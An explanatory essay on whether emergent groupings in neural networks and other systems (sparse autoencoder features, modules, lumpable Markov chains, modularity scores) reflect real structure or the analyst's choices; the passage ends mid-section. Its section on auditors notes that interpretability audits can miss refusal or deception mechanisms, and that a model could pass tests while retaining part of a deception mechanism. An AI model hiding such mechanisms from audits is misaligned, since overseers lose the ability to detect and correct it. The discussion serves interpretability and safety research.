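# Emergent structure as evidence of interpretability: when a system's groupings are read from its dynamics and when the analyst imposes them

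## What is emergent structure, and what would make it interpretable?

Emergent structure is organisation that appears in a system through its learning or dynamics, without a designer specifying it. Starlings form a flock although no bird has a plan of the flock. A neural network trained to classify photographs can develop units that together detect cars by their parts, although nobody reserved any units for cars. Researchers describe such structures as modules, clusters, levels or stages. These are all groupings, which divide a system's parts, states or responses into sets. We can ask of each grouping whether it belongs to the system or comes from the analysis, and whether it helps anyone understand what the system does.

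The answer matters particularly to interpretability research, which tries to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. If a network sorts itself into parts that each do one job, a person can study the parts one at a time. But studying parts that exist only in the analyst's diagram may teach very little about the network.

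### How a neural network works

A neural network consists of many simple units, also called neurons. For each input, every unit computes a number, its activation, by multiplying the activations of other units by weights, adding up the results and passing the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights stay fixed after training, so only the activations change from one input to the next. Designers arrange the units in architectural layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

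Most large language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added. Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's.

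Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one and computes the loss, a single number that grows with the error. For each weight, it then works out whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, with further examples. In supervised learning, people supply the desired outputs, such as the label "cat" for a photograph. Unsupervised learning looks for regularities in unlabelled data, as clustering algorithms do when they group nearby points. Language models fall somewhere between, since people don't have to label the data but there is still a desired output, which is the next token in the text.

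### Sparse autoencoders

Taking a network apart unit by unit is the obvious approach, but it mostly fails. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the reasons. Single units and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and whole layers seem too coarse. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in activation space. This works as long as only a few properties are present at once.

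A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector x of n numbers and turns it into a list f(x) of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

Here E and b hold learned weights, and σ is a function that allows no negative entries and leaves most entries at zero. The SAE then rebuilds the original vector from the list:

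x̂ = Df(x) + c

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the training loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)), with an extra term in some versions. The squared distance grows when the reconstruction is poor, S grows when the list is not sparse, and the analyst sets λ to balance the two. Each entry in the list has its own column in D, and that column is a direction in the network's activation space. These directions are the SAE's features (many papers call them latents). To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher collects the passages that activate it and looks for what they share. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often use a language model for this, which is called automatic labelling.

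An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as seems to happen in practice, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real networks may not use random directions as this test did, so the percentages may not carry over, but the gap between reconstruction and recovery probably does.

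### Emergence under supervision

*Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) describes a self-organising system as one whose organisation increases over time without an external agency imposing the change. Labels supplied by people are an outside influence on a network, but they specify only what it should output, not how its internal units divide the work. A group of internal units that comes to detect fur or curves is therefore emergent, provided that no one specified that group. A classifier's output units, one for each class, are not emergent, because the designer put them there. Activations in the layer just before the output are a harder case. They often cluster by class, because clustering makes the final step easy. No one specified these clusters, but the labels come close to determining them.

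There is a deeper difficulty, which is that an increase in organisation can depend on the grouping used to measure it. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, show this with a system of four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. They measure disorder by entropy, H = −Σ P log P, which is highest when all states are equally probable. At the start a1 and b1 have probability 0.1 each, and a2 and b2 have 0.4 each. Later a1 and a2 have 0.2 each, and b1 and b2 have 0.3 each. Three descriptions of this one change give different results:

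| Description of the system | Entropy at the start (bits) | Entropy later (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| {a1, a2} against {b1, b2} | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| {a1, b1} against {a2, b2} | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Order increases only in the middle row. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of observing systems, not a class of systems. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't imply that all descriptions are equally good. They recommend the description from which the system's next state is easiest to predict. Formal conditions on levels make this idea exact.

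### Three claims about a grouping

Someone who reports a module in a network may mean only that the grouping exists in the data analysed. In that case, a procedure applied to some weights, activations or responses returns this division, and the division reflects a regularity in those numbers. They may also mean that the grouping belongs to the system and matters to how it works, or that a person can correctly say what the group does. It is easy to move from one of these claims to the next, but each needs its own evidence.

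Evidence that a group matters usually comes from an intervention, a deliberate change to the system's internals. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing nine selected SAE features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on one in-context task, where the prompt itself shows the model what to do. Removing nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at about 94%. With a different task and a different type of SAE, removing five selected features left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the matched sets. This second effect was detectable but small, so groups can differ widely in how much they matter.

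A network's wiring can be divided into modules that barely differ in function. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports a carefully constructed example of a network with fairly strong structural modularity, meaning that its sub-networks connect only sparsely to each other, but almost no division of labour between them.

The clearest example of groups that exist only in the data comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then scored each description by how well a language model could use it to recognise the tokens that activated the feature.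 In the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise.

A model with random weights predicts text very badly whether or not anyone changes its activations, so it has no competence for a feature to contribute to. The groups of inputs were still real, and Heap and colleagues suspect that they come from a sparse structure in language itself, which random weights preserve or perhaps amplify. The descriptions also picked out the right tokens, but that is knowledge about text and doesn't show what a trained model does with it. However, the trained versions of the smallest models scored clearly better than the random ones, and features became less tied to single tokens in later layers only in trained models. SAEs therefore do seem to pick up something learned, but the usual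 scores are poor at showing it. The random copies serve as a null model, a comparison that lacks the structure in question.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, found groups of units that matter to a network's accuracy, but nobody can say what those groups do. They represented image classifiers as graphs, linking units either by the size of the weights between them or by the correlation of their activations, and used an algorithm to divide each graph into clusters. They then disabled the units of each cluster, one layer at a time, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling 19 random sets of the same size in the same layer. These groups were highly important more often than chance would explain. The typical group mattered more than the random sets in a large classifier trained on ImageNet, but less in a network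 of similar design trained on the small CIFAR-10 images.

At least some of these groups contribute to how their networks function. The units in a group also tended to respond strongly to a single synthetic image, which suggests that they handle related visual patterns, but the groups did not correspond to the classes that the network was sorting. Hod and colleagues offer their method as a way to decide which groups deserve a closer look, and say it is not designed to identify the sub-task a group performs.

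### Where the analyst's choices enter

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes realist clustering, which aims to discover meaningful real structure, from constructive clustering, which splits up data because the split is useful. He adds that the distinction is not clear cut. The same objects usually fall into real categories in many ways, and researchers have to decide which categories they want before any method can find them. So "discovered" and "imposed" are better understood as the ends of a scale. A grouping is closer to the discovered end when other reasonable choices produce the same grouping. In the study of networks, those choices are which parts to group, how to measure similarity, how many groups to form (or what threshold determines the number), and what to name the groups.

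*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists the choice of parts among the field's core open problems. Designers made a network's units for computing, not for explaining, so the units aren't a neutral starting point even though they come ready-made. SAE features are one alternative. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried another in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, splitting the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million weights, four layers) into simple pieces that had to add up to the original. As few pieces as possible should be necessary on any given input, and removing any combination of the unnecessary ones should leave the output intact. These demands tie the pieces closely to the model, but the preference for few and simple pieces comes from the analysts. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms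 exist in realistic networks.

Measures of similarity carry assumptions that are easy to miss. Hod and colleagues used absolute weights and squared correlations, so a unit that suppresses another counts as just as close to it as a unit that excites it. Someone studying opposition between units would want to distinguish the two. Clusters based on weights and clusters based on correlations did about equally well in their tests, which is some reassurance, but the two measures may still have picked out different groups. In a simulated swarm described by Gershenson and Heylighen, the choice of measure reverses the result. The agents start scattered and motionless, then gather, so the swarm becomes more ordered in its positions but less ordered in its velocities. Both results are correct, and which one gets reported depends on what the analyst is interested in.

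The analyst chooses an SAE's dictionary size, the number of features it can learn, before training. Leask and colleagues illustrate the effect of this choice with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for every combination, because representing a blue square with one feature is sparser than using separate features for "blue" and "square". They found the same pattern in real models, where a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They also found that adding some features from larger SAEs to a smaller one improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. To separate these new features from redundant ones, they needed a similarity threshold, which they set after exploring the data at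 0.7 for one family of SAEs and 0.4 for another. They call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend choosing a size that suits the task.

Names feel the most like discovery, perhaps because a good one seems obvious once someone has thought of it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The name "fish detector" would fit the relevant units on nearly every photograph in the dataset, but it would be wrong because the units detect fingers. A few pictures of fish with no hands in view would expose the mistake. We can trust a name more when it has passed more tests like this, which is why Sharkey and colleagues treat every description of a component as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

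### What a false division costs an auditor

An AI safety auditor checks a model for dangerous behaviour by testing its answers, and may also look inside it. To look inside, the auditor needs some way of dividing the model into parts, and that choice affects where they look. Sharkey and colleagues note that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. An auditor with only the first kind of SAE could search for the refusal mechanism, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the model has none.

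The designer's divisions, such as attention heads, carry a similar risk. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the components of the attention layers typically spanned several heads. An auditor who inspected such a model one head at a time could find nothing wrong in any of them and miss a computation spread across three. Acting on a false division may be worse than using one to search. If a developer deletes a module labeled "deception" that contains only part of the mechanism, the model might pass the tests that led to the label and still retain the rest of the mechanism.

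## When do a system's dynamics fix its levels?

For some systems, we can calculate whether a division is false, provided we know how the system moves from each detailed state to the next. We check whether we can predict the system's coarse future from a coarse description alone, without the finer details. If we can, the description has closure and is a candidate for a level of the system. Without closure, two situations with the same coarse description can have different coarse futures, because the description omits details that affect them.

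### Strong and weak interactions

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, identified a system's parts by how intensely its elements interact. A chart of who talks to whom in a society, for instance, shows dense clusters within larger clusters. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong inside its subsystems and weak, though not negligible, between them. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes two consequences he drew: each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate state.

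In a building, the air within a room soon reaches a roughly even temperature, while heat passes slowly through the walls. To predict how warm a room will be this evening, we need to know the average temperature of the room next door, but not where its radiator is. The average is enough because each room settles internally much faster than the rooms affect one another, a difference known as a separation of timescales. P2P Foundation's *Decomposable System* quotes a later formulation in which Simon identified this difference in speed as the special characteristic of such systems, at every level of the hierarchy.

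Simon also gave a reason to expect hierarchies in nature. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and the phone interrupts them with probability 0.01 for each part they add. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly he is working on. The other must start the whole watch again, and Simon calculated that this second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. The argument concerns systems that grow out of stable pieces. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together, so the argument gives little reason to expect such pieces in a trained network.

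Closure gives a sharper test than strength of interaction, which is a matter of degree. Simon conceded that where we stop dividing a system is "somewhat arbitrary".

### A grouping that closes exactly

A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends only on its present state, with fixed probabilities. Suppose we divide its states into groups B₁, …, Bₖ. The chain is strongly lumpable for this division if, for any two states m and m′ in the same group and for every group Bⱼ,

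Pr(next state is in Bⱼ | present state is m) = Pr(next state is in Bⱼ | present state is m′)

For groups of states to form a Markov chain of their own wherever the system starts, all the states in a group must have the same chance of moving into any given group. They may differ in which state of that group they move to. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) calls this condition Dynkin's criterion and notes that it is both necessary and sufficient.

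We can check the criterion by adding up the entries in each row of the transition matrix that correspond to moving into a given block. The sum must be the same for every state in a block (*Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models*, 2026). Here is a four-state chain constructed for illustration. The last two columns give the chance of moving into {1, 2} and into {1, 3}.

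| Present state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to {1, 2} | to {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Under the first grouping, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, every state has a 0.9 probability of staying in its group. The four-state chain therefore reduces to a two-state chain with the same probability of staying in its current state. Someone who knows only the current group can predict future groups as well as someone who knows the exact state.

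The grouping {1, 3} and {2, 4} does not close, because the chance of remaining in {1, 3} is 0.55 from state 1 and 0.65 from state 3. Knowing only that the system is in {1, 3} is therefore not enough for the best prediction. Only three of the 15 ways to divide four states into groups close. One keeps all the states separate, one puts them all together, and the third is {1, 2} and {3, 4}. In this sense the dynamics fix the level, because an analyst with no preference would end up with the same grouping.

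Most chains are less obliging. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) notes that some have no lumpable grouping between the two extremes.

The states in a closed group also need not be strongly linked to each other. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, discuss a standard model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step the model picks one of n molecules at random and, with probability q, moves it to the other chamber. If z molecules are in the first chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, so we can group all arrangements with the same z. With 40 molecules, this reduces about a trillion states to 41. Moving one molecule always changes z, so two arrangements in the same group never lead directly to each other, and a method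 that searched for densely connected states would miss this level.

### Slow groups and near misses

In the four-state chain, the closed groups are also strongly connected and slow to change, as the eigenvalues of the transition matrix show. From any starting probabilities, the chain approaches a final balance. The initial departure from that balance is the sum of three parts, which each step multiplies by the eigenvalues 0.8, about 0.30 and about 0.10 respectively (the remaining eigenvalue, 1, belongs to the final balance).

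Each step multiplies an imbalance between the groups by 0.8, which comes from the two-state chain (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). Imbalances inside the groups are multiplied by 0.30 or 0.10. After three steps, about half of an imbalance between the groups remains, but only about 3% or less of one inside them. The large gap between the eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.30 shows that there are two groups that mix slowly with each other. If the eigenvalues fell gradually, the dynamics would not determine a number of groups.

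Slowness and exact closure are separate properties. Suppose we change the first two rows slightly, so that state 1 leaves its group with probability 0.12 and state 2 with probability 0.08. The grouping no longer closes exactly, although the eigenvalue of 0.8 hardly moves. We would still want to use the grouping for most purposes, because states 1 and 2 mix so quickly that the average probability of leaving, about 0.10, predicts the long run well, as Simon's argument suggests.

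To compare near misses, we need a measure of how far a grouping is from closing. Write X for the detailed state and Z for its group. A common measure is

H(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ) − H(Zₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

which is the extra uncertainty about the next group, in bits, when we know only the present group. It is zero for a strongly lumpable chain. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* describes how researchers use a measure of this kind to search for the grouping under which a chain is "most" lumpable.

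A low value doesn't always mean a good grouping. The grouping {1, 3} and {2, 4} fails the exact test, yet its value is only about 0.007 bits once the chain has settled. The value is small mostly because the grouping predicts so little about the future. Knowing the present group reduces our uncertainty about the next one by only about 0.04 bits. For {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the reduction is 0.53 bits, out of the 0.58 bits that the full present state provides about the full next state.

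*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) studies the more demanding problem of recovering the probabilities of the detailed states from the coarse chain. Let P be the detailed transition matrix, Π the coarse one, and A a matrix that spreads each group's probability over its states. The error measure ‖ΠA − AP‖∞ compares taking a coarse step and then spreading the result with spreading first and then taking a detailed step. If it is zero, the coarse chain adds no new error as it runs. For the four-state chain with equal spreading it is 0.03, even though the grouping closes exactly, because states 1 and 2 enter state 4 more often than they enter state 3 and the coarse chain does not record this difference. A grouping that gives exact predictions about groups can therefore give only approximate predictions about states.

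### Closure in systems with longer histories

Many systems are not Markov chains in the variables we observe, because their past affects their future in ways the present observation doesn't capture. Rosas and colleagues extend the theory to these systems. They compare a good level to software, because a program that adds two numbers gives the same sum whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing.

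Their definitions rely on causal states. Two past histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Call the causal states of the detailed process E and those of the coarse process E′. We can also sort detailed histories by what they imply for the coarse future alone, and call the resulting states U. The three kinds of closure are then:

| Property | Formal condition | In words |
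|---|---|---|
| Informational closure | I(past of X; future of Z \| past of Z) = 0 | Once we know the coarse past, the details add nothing to our prediction of the coarse future |
| Causal closure | E′ and U correspond one to one | Every distinction that matters for the coarse future is visible in the coarse past |
| Computational closure | E′ = f*(E) for some function f* | We can get the causal states of the coarse process by merging those of the detailed process |

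Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. When the coarse variable depends only on the present detailed state, either one implies computational closure. They also show that, under mild conditions, the closed levels of a process correspond to strongly lumpable groupings of its causal states, so methods for finding lumpable groupings can help find levels.

Computational closure alone is weaker, as one of the paper's examples shows. A chain has states 1 to 4 and moves from 1 or 3 to a random member of {1, 2}, and from 2 or 4 to a random member of {3, 4}. Label {1, 2} as A and {3, 4} as B. If the chain starts with all states equally likely, the sequence of As and Bs is statistically identical to a series of fair coin tosses. Someone who sees only the letters can't predict the next one better than chance, although someone who knows the current state can predict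 it with certainty. The description in letters still satisfies computational closure. We therefore can't confirm a level from its own record alone and have to compare it with a finer description.

Rosas and colleagues calculate causal states from probabilities, so these states may not identify actual causes. They warn that a causal state is a best guess at a cause, and doesn't support conclusions about interventions, unless we observe the system fully or its observed probabilities would still hold under intervention.

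One of their examples is a neural network, although a very simple one. A Hopfield network is a model of memory in which n neurons switch on and off, and the weights store a set of patterns. Let Zᵘ be the overlap between the current activity and stored pattern u. The input to neuron j is then

hⱼ = Σᵤ pⱼᵘ Zᵘ

where pⱼᵘ is the value of neuron j in pattern u. These inputs determine the probabilities of everything that happens next, so the overlaps form a closed level. If a network of 1,000 neurons stores five patterns, five numbers are enough to describe its retrieval of memories.

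This is what a readable level in a neural network would ideally look like, but we can find it easily because a designer chose the patterns and calculated the weights from them. Nobody has a list of such patterns for a trained language model. The number of possible groupings also rises very fast with the number of states (ten states already allow 115,975), and Rosas and colleagues say that estimating causal states from data on large systems is a serious practical obstacle. Their theory assumes that the statistics of the process stay the same over time. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so we can't simply treat the passage from layer to layer as such a process.

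### Why closure is not enough

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) calls any informationally closed description an "emergent level". This broad usage is convenient, but it includes some very poor descriptions. If we put all of a system's states into a single group, we can predict with certainty that the system will still be in that group tomorrow. This description is perfectly closed for every system, so we learn nothing about a system from it.

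A search program could easily settle on the constant description, which assigns the same value to every state. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) points out that an objective that rewards simplicity and accurate self-prediction ranks this description above every real one, because nothing is simpler or easier to predict.

Rosas and colleagues discuss other empty cases. If part of a system is pure noise, the noise forms a closed description, since no detail elsewhere helps to predict it. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy counts as a separate level. They address these cases by comparing the causal states of closed descriptions. The noise and the constant description both have a single causal state, so they class both as computationally trivial. They treat the two copies as one. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) similarly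 requires a coarse-graining to be "admissible and nontrivial" before it counts as emergence.

Excluding trivial descriptions helps, but a closed, nontrivial description can still tell us very little. Suppose a ring has 100 cells, each of which is on or off. A cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now, and off otherwise. Rosas and colleagues show that under this rule the number of "on" cells stays odd if it starts odd, and even if it starts even. "Odd or even" is therefore a closed description, and it is nontrivial because the starting value can vary. But it keeps only one bit of information out of 100 and reveals almost nothing about which cells are on.

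Many accounts of emergence are about novelty, meaning that the whole has properties its parts lack. The review *Emergence* (2025) finds it unclear how the three closures relate to that idea. A coarse description can be closed, and therefore self-sufficient, without containing anything new or anything we wanted to know.

### A test on chaotic systems

*Null Controls* measures how often a reduction that keeps no information about a system's state passes a test for closure. The researchers took 129 chaotic systems from a public benchmark and reduced every state to zero. To test a reduction, they fitted a law to the reduced variables, ran it on its own and compared the result with the true trajectory. The reduction passed if its error, relative to the trajectory's spread, was below 0.25. The constant reduction passed on 124 systems with an error of exactly zero. The other five runs failed numerically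 because the test evaluates each system's equations at the origin, where those five systems' equations are undefined.

The researchers then added a second requirement, that a reduction should preserve observables chosen in advance. An observable is any quantity that we can compute from the full state. Let O(x) be the observables, Ō their average, and x̂ the state as rebuilt from the reduced variables. The score is

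1 − Σ‖O(x̂) − O(x)‖² / Σ‖O(x) − Ō‖²

where the sums run over a sample of states and the distances include a correction for differences of scale between observables. A reduction that keeps everything scores 1. A constant reduction scores zero or less, because it does no better than guessing the average. The researchers required a score above 0.5, and with this rule they rejected the constant reduction on all 129 systems.

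The paper also tested whether the two requirements together would accept a good reduction. It used 24 constructed systems with slow and fast variables, where the correct reduction keeps the slow ones. It compared these reductions with 72 nulls, which were constant reductions, random ones, and ones that kept the fast variables. Closure alone accepted 47 of the nulls. In one system that the paper examines closely, even the fast variables closed perfectly, because they decay to zero and are then easy to predict. The two requirements together accepted all 24 correct reductions and none of the nulls.

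In those 24 cases, however, the researchers supplied the correct reduction. When a procedure had to estimate it, the number the test accepted fell to 17. The test seems to tolerate very little error, since tilting the true reduction two to five degrees towards the fast variables was enough to make the test reject it. The researchers also chose only three types of null, so another kind of empty description might still pass.

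The results were worse on the public benchmark, where the test accepted no nontrivial reduction on any of the 129 systems, even when the procedure removed only one dimension. The procedure can find only flat subspaces, and the researchers say these systems' trajectories lie on curved surfaces. So the failure doesn't show that chaotic systems lack good levels. But it does mean the evidence for the combined test comes from systems built to have a known answer. The paper extends the same approach to neural networks by ablating SAE features and testing maps between models' representations.

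### What the analyst still chooses

Closure rules out many groupings, but a system can still have several good closed descriptions, and closure gives no basis for choosing among them. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk on a network whose nodes form tightly linked modules. Suppose two modules have 10 nodes each and three have 20. We can track the walker's exact node, only its module, or only whether that module has 10 nodes or 20. All three descriptions are closed, and each is coarser than the one before. A system made of two independent processes has a closed description of each, and neither is coarser than the other.

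A system's levels depend partly on which observables people choose, and people choose them for their own reasons. In the four-state chain, the closed grouping perfectly preserves whether the state is in {1, 2}. If we instead care about whether the state's number is odd, the same grouping is almost useless, and the only closed description that answers our question is the full chain. The dynamics are identical in both cases. Similarly, in interpretability research, a coarse description of a language model might predict the topic of its answers very well but lose whatever determines whether they are honest.

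The analyst also chooses the detailed description. A level is closed only relative to some finer set of variables, so a level that is closed relative to the activations we recorded might not be closed if we recorded more.

On the realist reading, closed levels are facts about the system to be discovered. Rosas and colleagues come close to this view when they call their arrangement of nested levels the "natural blueprint" of a system's functional architecture. The view has some support, since once we have fixed the detailed variables, whether a given grouping closes doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

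Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" sets a more pragmatic standard. On his view, a pattern is real if it supports efficient prediction, meaning that we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. His best-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules apply only to cells, but people can predict much of what happens by tracking "gliders", shapes that travel across the grid. Dennett allows a real pattern to have exceptions. He also accepts that two people can rely on different patterns in the same data, each tolerating a different amount of error, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

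Grouping the original chain's states into {1, 2} and {3, 4} meets both standards. It halves the number of states and keeps over 90% of the predictive information. In the altered chain, state 1 leaves its group slightly more often than state 2 does. The same grouping is then no longer exactly closed, but it is still a pattern in Dennett's sense, with a small loss of accuracy. Pure noise forms a closed description but contains no such pattern, because no description of it is shorter than a full list.

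Dennett's standard is probably more useful for trained networks. Rosas and colleagues say that lumpability is the exception, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would produce a network that satisfies an exact equation. But tolerating error gives the analyst back some of the freedom that exact closure removed. The analyst has to decide how much error is acceptable and which predictions matter, and a grouping can look real or spurious depending on those choices. A claim to have found a level in a network therefore needs to state both choices, which should preferably be made before the search begins.

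## Why do clustering methods find groups where there are none?

To test closure, we need to know how a system moves from one state to the next, and people who study trained networks rarely know this. They usually have a table of measurements or a map of connections, and they run a clustering algorithm on it. Most of these algorithms return groups whatever the input. In k-means, for instance, the analyst chooses a number k, and the algorithm looks for the k groups whose members lie closest to their group's centre. If we scatter points evenly over a square and set k to four, we get four groups. Hierarchical clustering starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, so the analyst can stop at any number of groups.

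Researchers haven't settled what a clustering algorithm should look for. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) mentions a proof by Kleinberg that no mathematical definition of a cluster of points can meet three intuitive requirements at once. Ackerman and Ben-David took a different approach and reached a contradictory conclusion.

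Getting groups from a clustering algorithm is almost no evidence that the data contain any. A high score for those groups is also easy to misread, because the algorithm has often searched through a vast number of groupings for the one that scores best.

### A score for modules

The most popular score for modules in a network is modularity, Q. It compares the edges inside each group with the number we would expect by chance:

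Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of edges inside a group, m is the number of edges in the whole network, and d is the group's total degree, which is the number of edges at each of its nodes, added up. The first term is the share of all edges that fall inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if we rewired the network at random but kept the number of edges at each node the same. Q is zero if we put all the nodes in one group, and it can't exceed 1.

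Two triangles joined by a single edge form a network with seven edges. Each triangle has three internal edges and a total degree of 7, so treating the triangles as separate groups gives a modularity of Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. This is a sensible result for a network with two obvious modules.

A plain ring of 12 nodes, each linked to its two neighbours, has no modules, because every node is in the same position as every other. But if we cut the ring into three arcs of four nodes, each arc has three edges inside it and a total degree of 8, so Q = 3 × [3/12 − (8/24)²], or about 0.42. This is higher than the score for the two triangles. Moving all three cuts one step round the ring doesn't change the score, and four arcs of three nodes get exactly the same score. Seven partitions tie for the best score, and any two neighbours are together in some of them and apart in others.

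In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy give a rule of thumb that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules. The ring exceeds this threshold, and larger rings exceed it easily, since the highest Q for a ring of S nodes is about 1 − 2/√S, or 0.98 for 10,000 nodes. Fortunato and Barthélemy add that Q is meaningful only when compared with its value for a random graph of the same size.

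Random graphs can also have high modularity (Q). In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. With 200 nodes and a chance of 0.02, a group of about 29 nodes chosen at random has about 8 links inside it. Yet they calculate that the whole graph can typically be divided into seven groups of this size with about 36 links inside each. Their formula then gives a Q of about 0.49, as high as in some graphs built with modules.

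This happens because there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that a few of them will, by luck, have far more links than average within their groups, and an optimiser finds those few. The second term in Q allows for chance in a partition that we chose beforehand, but not for the effect of searching through many partitions. Guimerà and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should always compare a network's best score with the best score for a random graph.

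### Merged modules and near ties

Maximizing modularity can also miss modules that do exist. Merging two groups raises Q whenever the number of edges between them is greater than d₁d₂/2m, where d₁ and d₂ are their total degrees. As m grows with the network, this threshold eventually falls below one. Merging two groups then raises Q even if only a single edge connects them, however dense each group is.

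Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this with a ring of cliques, which are groups whose members are all linked to one another. They use 30 cliques of five nodes and join neighbouring cliques by one edge. Each clique has a total degree of 22 and the network has 330 edges, so the threshold is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73. Treating each clique as a module gives Q = 0.876, while merging the cliques in pairs gives 0.888. With only 20 cliques, the threshold would be 1.1 and the cliques would stay separate. So whether two cliques count as one module depends on how many other cliques are in the network, an effect known as the resolution limit. Modules with fewer than about √(m/2) internal edges may be merged, and larger ones can be too if they share many edges with their neighbours.

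Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) show in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that adding an adjustable parameter to make the method look for larger or smaller modules doesn't solve the problem when modules differ widely in size. The method merges small modules at low settings and splits large ones at high settings. In their test networks, no setting avoided both errors, even though other methods found the modules easily.

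Even when the best partition is the right one, it may score only slightly higher than others. Good and colleagues show that in a network of 20 similar, sparsely connected groups, merging two of them lowers the modularity score, Q, by at most 0.005. Twenty connected groups can be combined in at least 2¹⁹ ways, or more than 500,000, and many of these partitions score almost as well as the best. The best partition therefore becomes harder to find as a network becomes more modular.

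Partitions with nearly tied scores can disagree even about their largest modules. Good and colleagues found this in the metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. They sampled many high-scoring partitions, kept the nine largest modules in each, which are the ones a biologist would be most likely to write about, and merged all the others into one. Merging would have made the partitions much more alike if they had disagreed mainly about small modules, but the average distance between them fell by only 0.05%, compared with 13% in a random graph with the same degrees. The partitions did agree on some other properties. Good and colleagues expect similar problems with other scores. These problems probably also arise when clustering the weights of a neural network.

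### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Another way to check a set of clusters is to test whether they differ, but the usual tests fail badly when run on the same data used to find the clusters.

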